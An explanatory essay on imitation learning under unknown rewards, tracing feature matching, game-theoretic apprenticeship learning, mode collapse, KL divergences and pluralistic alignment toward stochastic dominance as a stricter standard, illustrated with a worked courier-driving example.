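# Imitation learning that matches demonstrations across a range of reward functions

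## What does imitation learning promise when the reward is unknown?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of somebody performing it. It suits tasks that people can do but can't easily score. Driving is the usual example. A competent driver balances speed against following distance and lane changes without working out how many seconds one avoided lane change is worth. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could drive but did not believe they could confidently write down a formula for driving well. Robotics and autonomous driving were early applications, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, add video games, medical treatment decisions and text generation.

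When the reward is unknown, it isn't obvious what counts as successful imitation. For about twenty years, the standard answer has been that the program should do as well on average as the person demonstrating the task, whatever that person was trying to achieve. In *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) argue that this standard is too weak when the demonstrations contain several distinct ways of doing the task, and they propose a stricter one.

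### A courier crossing town

Suppose a courier drives parcels across a town. A *trajectory* is one complete trip, including every position of the car and every action of the driver. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The rule may involve chance, so running it many times produces a distribution of trajectories. The courier is the *demonstrator*, the recorded trips are the *demonstrations*, and the policy trained on them is the *imitator*.

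Suppose what matters about a trip is how many minutes it takes and how often the driver brakes hard, a rough measure of risk. These are *cost features*, meaning that lower values are better. The courier takes the motorway on half of the trips (20 minutes, 8 hard brakings) and back streets on the other half (40 minutes, 2 hard brakings), which averages to 30 minutes and 5 hard brakings per trip.

A *reward function* scores trajectories. The simplest kind puts a non-negative weight on each cost feature, adds up, and flips the sign. Writing $\phi(\tau)$ for the list of cost features of a trajectory $\tau$, and $w$ for the list of weights, the trajectory's total reward, or *return*, is

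$$R_w(\tau) = -\,w\cdot\phi(\tau).$$

With weights of 0.9 on minutes and 0.1 on hard brakings, a motorway trip has a return of −18.8 and a back-street trip −36.2. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the returns are −10.4 and −9.6, so the back-street trip ranks higher. A policy's *expected return* is the average return over its trajectories. The imitator's designer doesn't know the courier's weights and can only name a range of candidates, the *reward class*. Here the reward class is every pair of non-negative weights that sum to 1. We can fix the sum because scaling both weights by the same positive factor doesn't change any ranking.

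### Three ways to imitate

*Behavioural cloning* trains the policy to give high probability to the action that the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. The method needs no simulator and no further driving. However, one wrong turn puts the car on a street that the courier never drove, where the policy has no recorded actions to copy and makes more mistakes. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, restate the known worst-case result that if the policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in situations from the demonstrations, its expected number of errors over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. With a 1 percent error rate and 100 steps, that bound allows an error at every step. If the demonstrator also labels the situations that the imitator gets into, the growth drops to $T\epsilon$, or about one error over the same 100 steps.

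*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed this problem for optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a known reward) can then produce a policy for a candidate reward. But many reward functions explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. Every method of this kind therefore needs an extra principle for choosing among the candidates.

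*Adversarial imitation* trains two models against each other, an imitator and a discriminator. The discriminator receives a situation and an action and estimates the probability $D$ that the pair came from the demonstrator. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, the imitator receives a reward of $-\log(1-D)$ at each step, which is about 0.7 when $D$ is 0.5 and about 2.3 when $D$ is 0.9. The imitator improves by reinforcement learning, the discriminator retrains on the imitator's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. Because the imitator chooses its own actions during training, it gets practice in the situations where behavioural cloning goes wrong.

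All three families are in use today, and the oldest, behavioural cloning, is probably the most widespread. Sun and van der Schaar point out that language models are trained this way both in pre-training and in later fine-tuning on example answers. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word fragment. The data have changed more than the principle. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice in robotics and language modelling as pooling recordings of many people who want different things and training one joint model on them.

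### Equal averages give equal expected returns

The guarantee that connects this work to unknown rewards takes two lines of algebra. Let $\mu(\pi)$ stand for the average cost features of a policy $\pi$, and $\mu_D$ for the demonstrator's. An average of weighted sums is the weighted sum of the averages, so

$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[R_w(\tau)] = -\,w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

The weights factor out of the average. If the imitator's trips also average 30 minutes and 5 hard brakings, then its expected return equals the courier's for every $w$ in the class, so the designer doesn't need to know the courier's weights. For example, both returns are −27.5 under the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and −10 under 0.2 and 0.8.

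Exact equality is too much to hope for, but a near miss costs little:

$$|\,w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_D\,|\;\le\;\lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu_D\rVert_2\;\le\;\epsilon.$$

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because weights summing to 1 form a vector of length at most 1, and the two sets of averages are assumed to lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other. If the imitator averages 31 minutes and 5.5 hard brakings, the distance is $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}$, about 1.12, and the actual loss of expected return ranges from 0.5 (all the weight on braking) to 1 (all the weight on time).

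Abbeel and Ng supplied both this argument and an algorithm for getting the averages close. Their version measures features at each moment of driving and adds them up over the trip, with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that makes later moments count for less. The algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it searches for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, trains a policy that is optimal for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. When the widest margin falls to $\epsilon$, some mixture of the listed policies has average features within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. Running a mixture means drawing one policy at random at the start of the trip and following it to the end. The guarantee holds even if the algorithm never finds the demonstrator's own weights.

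The averages come from a finite number of demonstrations, which adds a second source of error. With $k$ features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations suffice for the guarantee to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. For ten features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95 percent confidence, that comes to about 12,000 trips. This is a worst-case figure, and their experiments got by on far less. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where the experimenters had set the reward themselves and could check the result, the algorithm approached the demonstrator's performance with far fewer recorded trajectories than methods that copied actions directly.

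The driving experiment is more famous but is weaker evidence for the bound. One of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, and each time the algorithm found a policy with recognizably the same style. There was no true reward to score the results with, and the authors selected the policies by inspection. Some of the imitator's averages were far from the demonstrator's. In the nasty style, the demonstrator spent 47 percent of the time in the middle lane and the imitator 32 percent. Each style also had its own demonstration and its own policy, so the experiment did not require one imitator to handle several styles.

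The obvious objection is that somebody must choose the features. If the courier also cares about noise in residential streets and nobody measured it, matching the average time and braking does not guarantee matching the noise. Abbeel and Ng show that the harm is proportional to the part of the reward that the features miss. They also mention the extreme remedy of using a separate feature for every combination of situation and action, which current theory in effect adopts. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes most existing algorithms, including behavioural cloning and GAIL, as attempts to match the demonstrator's *occupancy measure*, meaning how often each action occurs in each situation. Any reward that adds up step by step is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so the 2004 argument also holds for a much larger class of rewards, though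 there are many more quantities to match.

### A game against the worst weights

Because the bound is on an absolute difference, it keeps the imitator's performance within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's whether the demonstrator drives well or badly. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire noticed that feature matching ignores something the designer usually knows, which is whether more or less of a feature is better. For example, designers know that less hard braking is better.

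They set up a two-player game. One player picks the imitator's policy, the other picks the weights, and the first player's winnings are the imitator's advantage over the demonstrator. In terms of cost features, the value of the game is

$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\;\big[\,w\cdot\mu_D - w\cdot\mu(\pi)\,\big],$$

where $w$ ranges over non-negative weights that sum to 1 and $\pi$ may be a mixture of policies. This value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem the order of play makes no difference, so let the weights come first. The policy player can then answer with the best policy for those weights, and the best policy is at least as good as the demonstrator.

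Whether $v^*$ exceeds zero depends on which roads are available. If the motorway and the back streets are the only routes, any change that saves minutes adds hard brakings and vice versa, so no imitator beats the courier's half-and-half mix under every weighting, and $v^*$ is zero. Suppose there is also a ring road that takes 25 minutes with 4 hard brakings. An imitator that always takes it improves on the courier's averages by 5 minutes and 1 braking, so its worst-case advantage is 1. An imitator can do better still by taking the ring road on 13 trips out of 17 and the back streets on the other 4, never using the motorway even though half of the demonstrations did. Its averages are about 28.5 minutes and 3.5 hard brakings, an advantage of roughly 1.47 on both features and therefore under every weighting. The exact mixture depends on the units and would shift if time were measured in seconds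 instead of minutes.

To find such mixtures, Syed and Schapire keep a weight on each feature. In each round, they train the best policy for the current weights, then shift weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the demonstrator. The final imitator is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. Given enough rounds and demonstrations, its expected return is, with high probability, at least the demonstrator's plus $v^*$ minus $\epsilon$. This is only a lower bound, so the imitator is no longer limited to matching a poor demonstrator.

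Syed and Schapire's driving simulation indicates the size of the effect. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, which occurred 1.1 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method had the same collision rate, while the game-based imitator drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The game-based imitator drove at medium speed and did neither. But a version of the algorithm that saw no demonstrations produced the same reported results, so in that case the improvement came from the signs of the features, with no visible contribution from the demonstrations. If the second driver did value collisions, his reward function lay outside the class, and a faithful copy would have served him better than the imitator did. When the sign of a feature is in doubt, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature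 and its negative. Doing so for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero and reduces the method to plain mimicry.

### What the average leaves open

So the imitator's single policy is guaranteed an expected return no more than $\epsilon$ below the demonstrator's for every reward function in the class. This is a strong guarantee when the reward is unknown, but it applies only to the mean return under each reward function and does not constrain how returns spread around that mean.

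Under the earlier weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the courier's trips have returns of −18.8 and −36.2. An imitator whose every trip takes 30 minutes with 5 hard brakings has a return of −27.5 each time. Another might alternate between 10-minute trips with 10 hard brakings and 50-minute trips with none, for returns of −10 and −45. Both match the courier's averages exactly, so both satisfy the guarantee with zero error under every weighting, but only the second would miss a 45-minute deadline, on every other trip.

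Lazzati and Metelli also complain that standard imitation learning in general copies average performance and ignores the demonstrator's attitude to risk, which may be what is most worth copying in driving or finance. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that inverse reinforcement learning methods in the tradition of Abbeel and Ng, including deep-learning versions, match only the expected return. Richer features don't fix this, because an imitator can match the occupancy measure perfectly and still produce a different spread of returns. Suppose the motorway and back-street routes cross the river at the same bridge, halfway, and the courier always finishes a trip the way he began it. An imitator that decides afresh at the bridge uses every road exactly as often as he does, but half of its trips combine one fast half with one slow half and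 take 30 minutes, unlike any trip in the demonstrations.

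## How can an imitator match the average and lose the behaviours behind it?

In this example, two groups of drivers replace the single courier, and each group supplies half of the demonstrations. Each trip is scored on time and risk in arbitrary units, where lower is better. One group drives fast and takes chances, scoring 2 for time and 8 for risk, or (2, 8). The other group drives slowly and carefully, scoring (8, 2). The average demonstration therefore scores (5, 5).

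Suppose an imitator always takes another route, which nobody demonstrated and which has a cost of (4, 4). With a weight of $w$ on time and $1-w$ on risk, this route has a weighted cost of 4 for every $w$, while the demonstrations average 5. The imitator therefore beats the demonstrators' expected return under every reward function in the class, so it clearly succeeds by the standard of the previous section. Yet it never does what either group did. Someone who cares only about time got a cost of 2 on half of the demonstrated trips, but gets a cost of 4 on every trip with the imitator.

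That person is better off in some ways, because the trips with a time cost of 8 have gone too and the average time cost has fallen from 5 to 4. But if a parcel has to arrive within a time cost of 3, the success rate has dropped from a half to zero.

How much the compromise hurts depends on the weights. A fast trip has a weighted cost of $8-6w$, a slow trip $2+6w$, and the compromise 4, so the compromise beats both when $w$ lies between 1/3 and 2/3. People with weights in that range lose nothing, because they get something better than any demonstration. Outside that range, one of the demonstrated behaviours is better than the compromise, and the people who drove that way probably had such weights. A fast driver with $w=0.9$ has a weighted cost of 2.6 when driving and 4 with the imitator, and so does a slow driver with $w=0.1$. Both are better off by their own weights without the imitator,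 even though it beats the average of the two demonstrated behaviours for every $w$.

### An average puts no value on variety

That imitator was trained correctly. Moving probability from a lower-return behaviour to a higher-return one always raises a policy's expected return. If two behaviours have the same return, every mixture of them has the same expected return, so the objective doesn't preserve any particular mixture.

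A *mode* is a distinct cluster of behaviours, and *mode collapse* is the loss of all but one or a few modes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-return objective itself. Designers often add a penalty for straying from a reference policy, but the penalty only opposes that pressure without removing it, and it needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, which increases the reward for rare outcomes. The policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their original rewards. For example, if one outcome has twice the reward of another, the policy produces it twice as often. This method requires a known reward, which an imitator doesn't have.

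Imitation methods that use reinforcement learning as an inner step face the same pressure. Adversarial imitation partly corrects for it because the reward changes during training. If the imitator stops driving slowly, slow driving becomes a reliable sign of a demonstration, and the discriminator's reward for it rises.

### The average of two good actions can be a bad one

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, describe a racing driver who steers sometimes left and sometimes right around an obstacle. Write left as −1 and right as +1, and suppose that the imitator outputs a single steering value $a$ and trains by minimising squared error. If half of the demonstrations go each way, the average error is

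$$\tfrac12(a+1)^2+\tfrac12(a-1)^2 = a^2+1,$$

which is smallest at $a=0$, straight into the obstacle. A fixed amount of random noise around $a$ doesn't help, because the demonstrations are still most likely when the noise centres on zero.

Unlike the (4, 4) route, a crash has no merits, so this failure also lowers the expected return, and an ordinary performance test would catch it. The failure comes from the form of the policy. A policy that assigns separate probabilities to left, straight and right can avoid it by giving left and right a half each and straight zero. Language models work this way, assigning a probability to every possible next word fragment.

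For continuous actions, roboticists often use *generative policies*, neural networks that turn random noise into an action. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that these policies have a milder version of the same problem. If the action varies continuously with the noise, the network can't produce both −1 and +1 without also producing the values between them. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 1 and the action can change by at most $L$ units per unit of noise, crossing from −1 to +1 takes up at least $2/L$ of the noise range. With $L=20$, at least one action in ten falls between the two demonstrated ones. With $L=200$, the minimum is one in a hundred, but a tiny change in the noise can then reverse the steering. Experiments on simulated navigation and on a physical robot with two ways of handling an object support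 this account.

The problem seems to be rarer on standard tests than the obstacle example suggests. Datres and colleagues also find that the usual robotic simulation benchmarks contain few situations with several distinct demonstrated actions, and that plain regression remains competitive there. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compares popular generative policies on common benchmarks and attributes their success to computing the action in several steps, with supervision of each step and some added randomness, rather than to representing several modes. A two-step regression policy built on that principle essentially matched one of the leading types of generative policy. But benchmarks with few such situations can't show whether representing several modes matters where they are more common, as one would expect in pooled recordings of people with different aims.

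### Routes that share a state

A policy can also lose behaviours because it has no memory. In the courier's bridge example from the end of the previous section, suppose each of the two legs costs (1, 4) if driven fast and (4, 1) if driven slowly. The demonstrators drive both legs at the same speed, so their trips cost (2, 8) or (8, 2). The imitator is *memoryless*, meaning it chooses its actions from the current situation alone, and it leaves the bridge fast half of the time, whether it arrived fast or slowly.

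| Cost of the trip (time, risk) | Share of demonstrations | Share of the imitator's trips |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 1/2 |
| (8, 2) | 1/2 | 1/4 |

As in the courier's case, the frequencies of actions in each situation are identical, and so are the expected returns under every weighting. But someone who cares only about time gets a cost of 2 on a quarter of the trips instead of half. With more legs, the original behaviours become very rare. Over ten legs, only two of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of choices are fast throughout or slow throughout.

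A policy with memory could retain the first choice while crossing the bridge. Language models largely avoid this problem because each new word fragment can depend on all the preceding text.

### Covering every mode or settling on one

If averages lose too much, an obvious alternative is to compare whole distributions. The usual tool is a *divergence*, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let $q(\tau)$ be the probability that the demonstrators produce a trajectory $\tau$, and $p(\tau)$ the probability that the imitator does. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has a forward and a reverse version:

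$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\log\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

The forward version is infinite if the demonstrators produce any trajectory that the imitator never does. Minimising it makes the imitator spread out until it has some chance of producing everything in the demonstrations, which is called *mode-covering* behaviour. The reverse version is infinite if the imitator does something the demonstrators never do, but a behaviour that the imitator omits adds nothing to the sum. Minimising it tends to make the imitator settle on one or a few of the demonstrated behaviours, which is called *mode-seeking* behaviour.

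If half of the demonstrations are slow and an imitator always drives fast, the forward divergence is infinite and the reverse divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69. *TMPO* (2026), which applies these ideas to training diffusion models, describes collapse to a single mode under reverse KL as unpenalized. The missing slow trips do add nothing to the reverse divergence, but the total is still 0.69 because the imitator drives fast twice as often as the demonstrations do. The choice of divergence matters when the imitator can't reproduce the demonstrations exactly; when it can, minimizing either one gives the same result.

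Ke and colleagues built a small test of this kind. The demonstrators choose actions *a* and *b* equally often and never choose *c*. The imitator must use one of three policies: always *a*, always *b*, or a mixed policy that takes *a* and *b* with probability $\epsilon$ each and *c* the rest of the time. Minimising forward KL selects the mixed policy for every $\epsilon$ above zero, because the other two have infinite divergence. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the mixed policy takes the undemonstrated action 80 percent of the time. Minimising reverse KL selects one of the two single-action policies. GAIL in effect minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric divergence related to KL, and the policy this selects depends on $\epsilon$. A calculation for this test gives the mixed policy a lower divergence than the single-action policies when it takes *c* 20 percent of the time, but a higher one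 when it takes *c* 80 percent of the time.

This explains why the literature gives conflicting advice. *f-GAIL* (2020) recommends forward KL for learning several modes, and proposes learning the divergence itself from the demonstrations. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) describes forward KL as mode-averaging and potentially dangerous, and accepts the reduced variety of reverse KL for safety. The two positions are compatible, because only a policy too rigid to represent two modes separately has to cover the space between them as well. Ke and colleagues prefer reverse KL, arguing that always turning left around a tree is better than sometimes hitting it. Their evidence on this point comes from the three-action test and a nine-cell grid. Their larger experiments, with simulated robots, used demonstrations from a trained policy with a single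 mode, so the results can't show how the divergences handle several.

A small enough forward KL divergence ensures that the imitator reproduces the trips of both groups of drivers. By Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* restates, a forward divergence below $\delta$ keeps every trajectory's probability within $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ of its probability in the demonstrations. With $\delta=0.02$, that bound is 0.1, so the imitator produces each group's trip at least 40 percent of the time.

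But the guarantee concerns whole trajectories, and imitation methods commonly compare individual situations and actions instead. Ke and colleagues do this because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with length, so estimating their distribution would take too many samples. They prove that the divergence between situation-action frequencies is never larger than the corresponding divergence between trajectories. In the two-leg example, the situation-action divergence is zero but the trajectory divergence is not. Even if it were trained by comparing trajectories, the memoryless imitator couldn't reproduce both behaviours. Under forward KL, its best option is the half-and-half choice on each leg, which mixes the two behaviours within a trip. Under reverse KL, its best option is to drive the same way on every trip, which omits one of them. The trajectory divergence is $\log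 2$ in both cases.

These divergences also treat every departure from the demonstrations as an error. A trip costing (1, 7) improves on one costing (2, 8) in both respects, yet an imitator that replaced all its (2, 8) trips with (1, 7) trips would have an infinite forward divergence. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that early in training the imitator's behaviour often hardly overlaps with the demonstrator's, and divergences of this family then give a weak or unstable training signal.

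### What makes an imitator pluralistic

Farajzadeh and colleagues call an imitator *pluralistic* if it learns to support qualitatively distinct demonstrations. In the two-group example, an imitator that produces (2, 8) on half of its trips and (8, 2) on the other half is pluralistic, while one that always produces (4, 4) is not. The imitator doesn't have to copy the demonstrations exactly, since one that alternated between (1, 7) and (7, 1) would still support both ways of driving and would improve on each.

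The word also has a wider use in work on language models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings. An *Overton pluralistic* model includes the whole range of reasonable answers in its response, a *steerably pluralistic* model adopts a particular perspective on request, and a *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps this division and adds the question of whose judgments define success, whether those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup.

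Distributional pluralism comes closest to what the drivers need, but it requires the imitator to match the demonstrators. The imitator that alternates between (1, 7) and (7, 1) fails this standard because no demonstrator produced those trips. The standard also ties the imitator to the proportions in the data. If nine tenths of the recorded trips were fast, a distributionally pluralistic imitator would drive slowly one time in ten. Sorensen and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a model would often repeat a common opinion even if it were harmful. They also ask who the reference population should be for a general-purpose language model. In imitation learning, it tends to be whoever supplied the recordings, which may be an accident of data collection.

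An imitator that copies both groups doesn't always give customers the trip they prefer. A customer who cares only about time gets a slow trip on half of their trips, for an average time cost of 5, while the compromise would have averaged 4. If the customer can ask for a fast trip, a steerable imitator is better than either. If they can't, variety helps when a deadline makes occasional fast trips valuable, or when the customer can choose among several proposals. With five independently drawn routes, the chance that at least one is fast is 31 in 32. Sorensen and colleagues themselves warn that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

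They argue for pluralism partly because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs, implicitly fits an average preference and so treats disagreement as noise. They also report initial evidence that standard alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) responds to the same averaging in RLHF with a method meant to guarantee improvement for individual users whose preferences differ.

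### When one good answer is enough

Losing behaviours matters only if the differences between demonstrations are worth keeping, and often they aren't. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, argue that a language model usually needs to produce only one good answer. A correct solution to a mathematical olympiad problem can be written in an enormous number of ways, counting differences in wording and punctuation, and any of them earns full marks. Their formal goal is the familiar one of an expected reward within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, with no requirement on how the imitator's answers are distributed.

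They show that matching the demonstrator's distribution can be impossible even when earning the reward is trivial. Suppose there are infinitely many questions and every answer to every question is correct. Then any policy is perfect without training. But however many demonstrations an imitator sees, it can't determine how often the demonstrator would give each answer to a question that hasn't come up yet.

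Likelihood training, the standard way of fitting a language model to demonstrations, can also miss the correct answers. Suppose the only possible answers are 0 and 1, and the reward function is either a strict one that accepts only 0 or a lenient one that accepts both. The strict one is true, so every demonstration is a 0, which is consistent with both candidates. If the policy class contains every policy that either candidate would accept, a policy can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still answer 1 to every new question.

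The method that Joshi and colleagues propose resembles Syed and Schapire's game, with a weight on each candidate reward function. In the simplest version every demonstration is correct, and all of the weights start at 1. For each question, the program

1. gives the answer whose accepting candidates have the largest total weight,
2. receives a demonstrated answer and discards every candidate that rejects it, and
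3. doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the program's own answer.

The total weight can't grow, because the program's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the doubling never adds more than the discarding removes. The weight of the true reward function doubles with every mistake. With 1,024 candidates, the program can make at most ten mistakes, because an eleventh would push that weight above the total. This bound doesn't depend on how many correct answers there are.

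The guarantee holds for all of the consistent candidates at once, but the version for imperfect demonstrators is again about expected reward, and the imitator that always takes the (4, 4) route already meets that standard. The main question is whether a single reward function applies to everybody. For a proof, it more or less does, and the demonstrations differ only in ways that the marking ignores. The drivers, however, disagree about what makes a trip good, so replacing one group's behaviour with the other's makes somebody worse off.

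When people disagree on a question, Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model should give a fuller answer that reflects its uncertainty, instead of imitating the spread of opinion in some population. This is close to Overton pluralism, so the two camps disagree less about written advice than it first appears. The suggestion doesn't apply to driving, because a car can't take both routes.

One good behaviour is therefore enough for proofs, for programs that only have to work, and for getting around a tree. By contrast, when simulating a population's answers to a survey, the goal is to reproduce the whole distribution of answers. *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations* (Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues, 2025) gives personalised human-robot interaction and quick adaptation to new conditions as further cases where a range of behaviours is useful. The paper considers only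 demonstrations that all perform the task well, because people also differ in their mistakes. In one of its examples, a four-legged robot learns from demonstrations at 1 and 3 metres per second and should also be able to run at 2, so in this case a value between two demonstrated behaviours is a good one.

Recommendations are harder to classify. Joshi and colleagues treat recommendation as a task where several items can satisfy a request and the system needs to give only one. That is right if the person asking would be happy with any of those items. But if people who make the same request want different things, a system that always recommends the same item can have a good average rating and still never suit some of them.

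## What does stochastic dominance demand across many reward functions?

The (4, 4) route from the previous section improves the average trip but eliminates every trip that would meet a tight deadline. A guarantee that rules it out has to cover the whole distribution of returns. *Stochastic dominance*, long used in economics and statistics to compare gambles, does this. The definition is simplest for a single reward function. For many reward functions, it can be defined in two ways, and the stricter one rules out some imitators that are acceptable under every weighted-sum reward.

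### Dominance under one reward function

Fix the weights, so that each trip has one return. A return distribution has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if it is at least as likely to reach every threshold. If $R_I$ is the return of a random trip by the imitator and $R_D$ the return of a random demonstration, the condition is

$$P(R_I\ge t)\;\ge\;P(R_D\ge t)\quad\text{for every threshold } t.$$

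For someone who puts a weight of 0.9 on time and 0.1 on risk, the fast demonstrations have a return of −2.6 and the slow ones −7.4, so half of the demonstrations reach a threshold of −3. The imitator that always takes the (4, 4) route always has a return of −4, which is below the threshold. Because it reaches this threshold less often than the demonstrations do, it doesn't dominate them, even though its expected return is higher by 1.

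An equivalent test compares quantiles. The dominating variable has the larger quantile at every percentile, as *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) puts it. When both sides have the same number of equally likely trips, that means sorting each list from best to worst and comparing them position by position. The table does this with weighted costs, where lower is better.

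| Weights (time, risk) | Demonstrations (2, 8) and (8, 2) | Always (4, 4) | Even mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 and 8 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 7 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 2.6 and 7.4 | 4 and 4 | 2.5 and 6.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 5 and 5 | 4 and 4 | 4.5 and 4.5 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 2.6 and 7.4 | 4 and 4 | 2.5 and 6.5 |

The even mix is at least as good as the demonstrations at both positions in every row. The same holds under all other weightings, because (2, 7) is no worse than (2, 8) on either feature and (7, 2) is no worse than (8, 2). The (4, 4) imitator fails the dominance test whenever one weight exceeds 2/3. But its average cost is 4 under every weighting, against 4.5 for the even mix, so requiring dominance here lowers expected return.

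The last of the three equivalent definitions uses a *utility function* $u$, which translates a return into how much somebody values it. First-order dominance holds exactly when

$$\mathbb E[u(R_I)]\;\ge\;\mathbb E[u(R_D)]\quad\text{for every non-decreasing } u.$$

If the imitator's return is at least as high as the demonstrator's at every position in the sorted lists, then so is its utility under any non-decreasing utility function, and therefore its average utility. Conversely, a function that is 1 at or above a threshold and 0 below it is non-decreasing, as for a customer with a deadline, and its average is the probability of reaching the threshold. If the imitator's average utility is at least as high for every non-decreasing function, it is therefore at least as likely as the demonstrator to reach any threshold.

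Setting $u(r)=r$ gives the expected return, so first-order dominance implies the older guarantee. If the two average returns are equal, dominance is possible only when the distributions are identical, because a higher return at one position in the sorted lists would require a lower return at another. The memoryless imitator that chose its speed afresh at the bridge matches the demonstrations' average returns but not their distribution, so it does not dominate them.

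### Second-order dominance accepts the compromise

*Second-order stochastic dominance* requires the same inequality only for utility functions that are non-decreasing and concave. Concavity means that each extra unit of return is worth no more than the one before, so a person with such a utility never prefers a gamble to receiving its average for certain. *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (Light, 2026) describes both kinds of dominance through families of *test functions*, which assign a number to each outcome. One distribution dominates another if every test function in the family has at least as high an average under the first as under the second, so a smaller family makes dominance easier to achieve.

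Second-order dominance is too easy to achieve in this case. The (4, 4) imitator has a certain cost of 4, which is better than a certain cost of 5, and anyone with a concave utility finds a certain cost of 5 at least as good as a gamble that averages 5. The imitator therefore has second-order dominance over the demonstrations under every weighting, and even a (5, 5) route would. Second-order dominance is a reasonable standard if the only worry is bad trips, since it never lets the average of the worst tenth (or any other worst fraction) get worse. But it lets an imitator give up the best trips in exchange for certainty.

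### Where the reward class comes from

Farajzadeh and colleagues aim for dominance across a range of reward functions, which somebody has to choose. The easiest choice is the one used so far, every set of non-negative weights. Statisticians have studied dominance over this class for other reasons. In *The linear stochastic order and directed inference for multivariate ordered distributions*, Davidov and Peddada (2013) define the *linear stochastic order* to compare treated and untreated laboratory animals on several measurements at once, such as gait and response to a tail pinch. One group exceeds another in this order if, for every set of non-negative weights, the weighted sum of its measurements has first-order dominance over the same sum for the other group.

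How much dominance demands depends heavily on the width of the class. If the weight on time could only lie between 1/3 and 2/3, the (4, 4) imitator would pass, because it beats both demonstrations within that range. Allowing a weight of 0.7 would exclude it, since the fast trip then costs 3.8 and the imitator costs 4. If the class allows weights of either sign, in case somebody enjoys risk, the imitator must dominate under both $w$ and $-w$, so its weighted cost must have the same distribution as the demonstrations' for every $w$. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all weighted sums determine the joint distribution of the features. The imitator would therefore have to reproduce the demonstrated combinations of time and risk exactly and could not improve on them. Syed and Schapire's game reduced to mimicry for a similar reason when they included every feature together with its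 negative.

A designer can also derive the class of reward functions from the demonstrations. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. According to *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), the original definition required the demonstrator's action to be optimal in every situation, including those the demonstrator never reaches. The paper's own definition requires only that the demonstrator's policy achieve the highest possible expected return from the start. This admits more reward functions, and a policy trained on any of them still acts as the demonstrator did in the situations the demonstrator reached.

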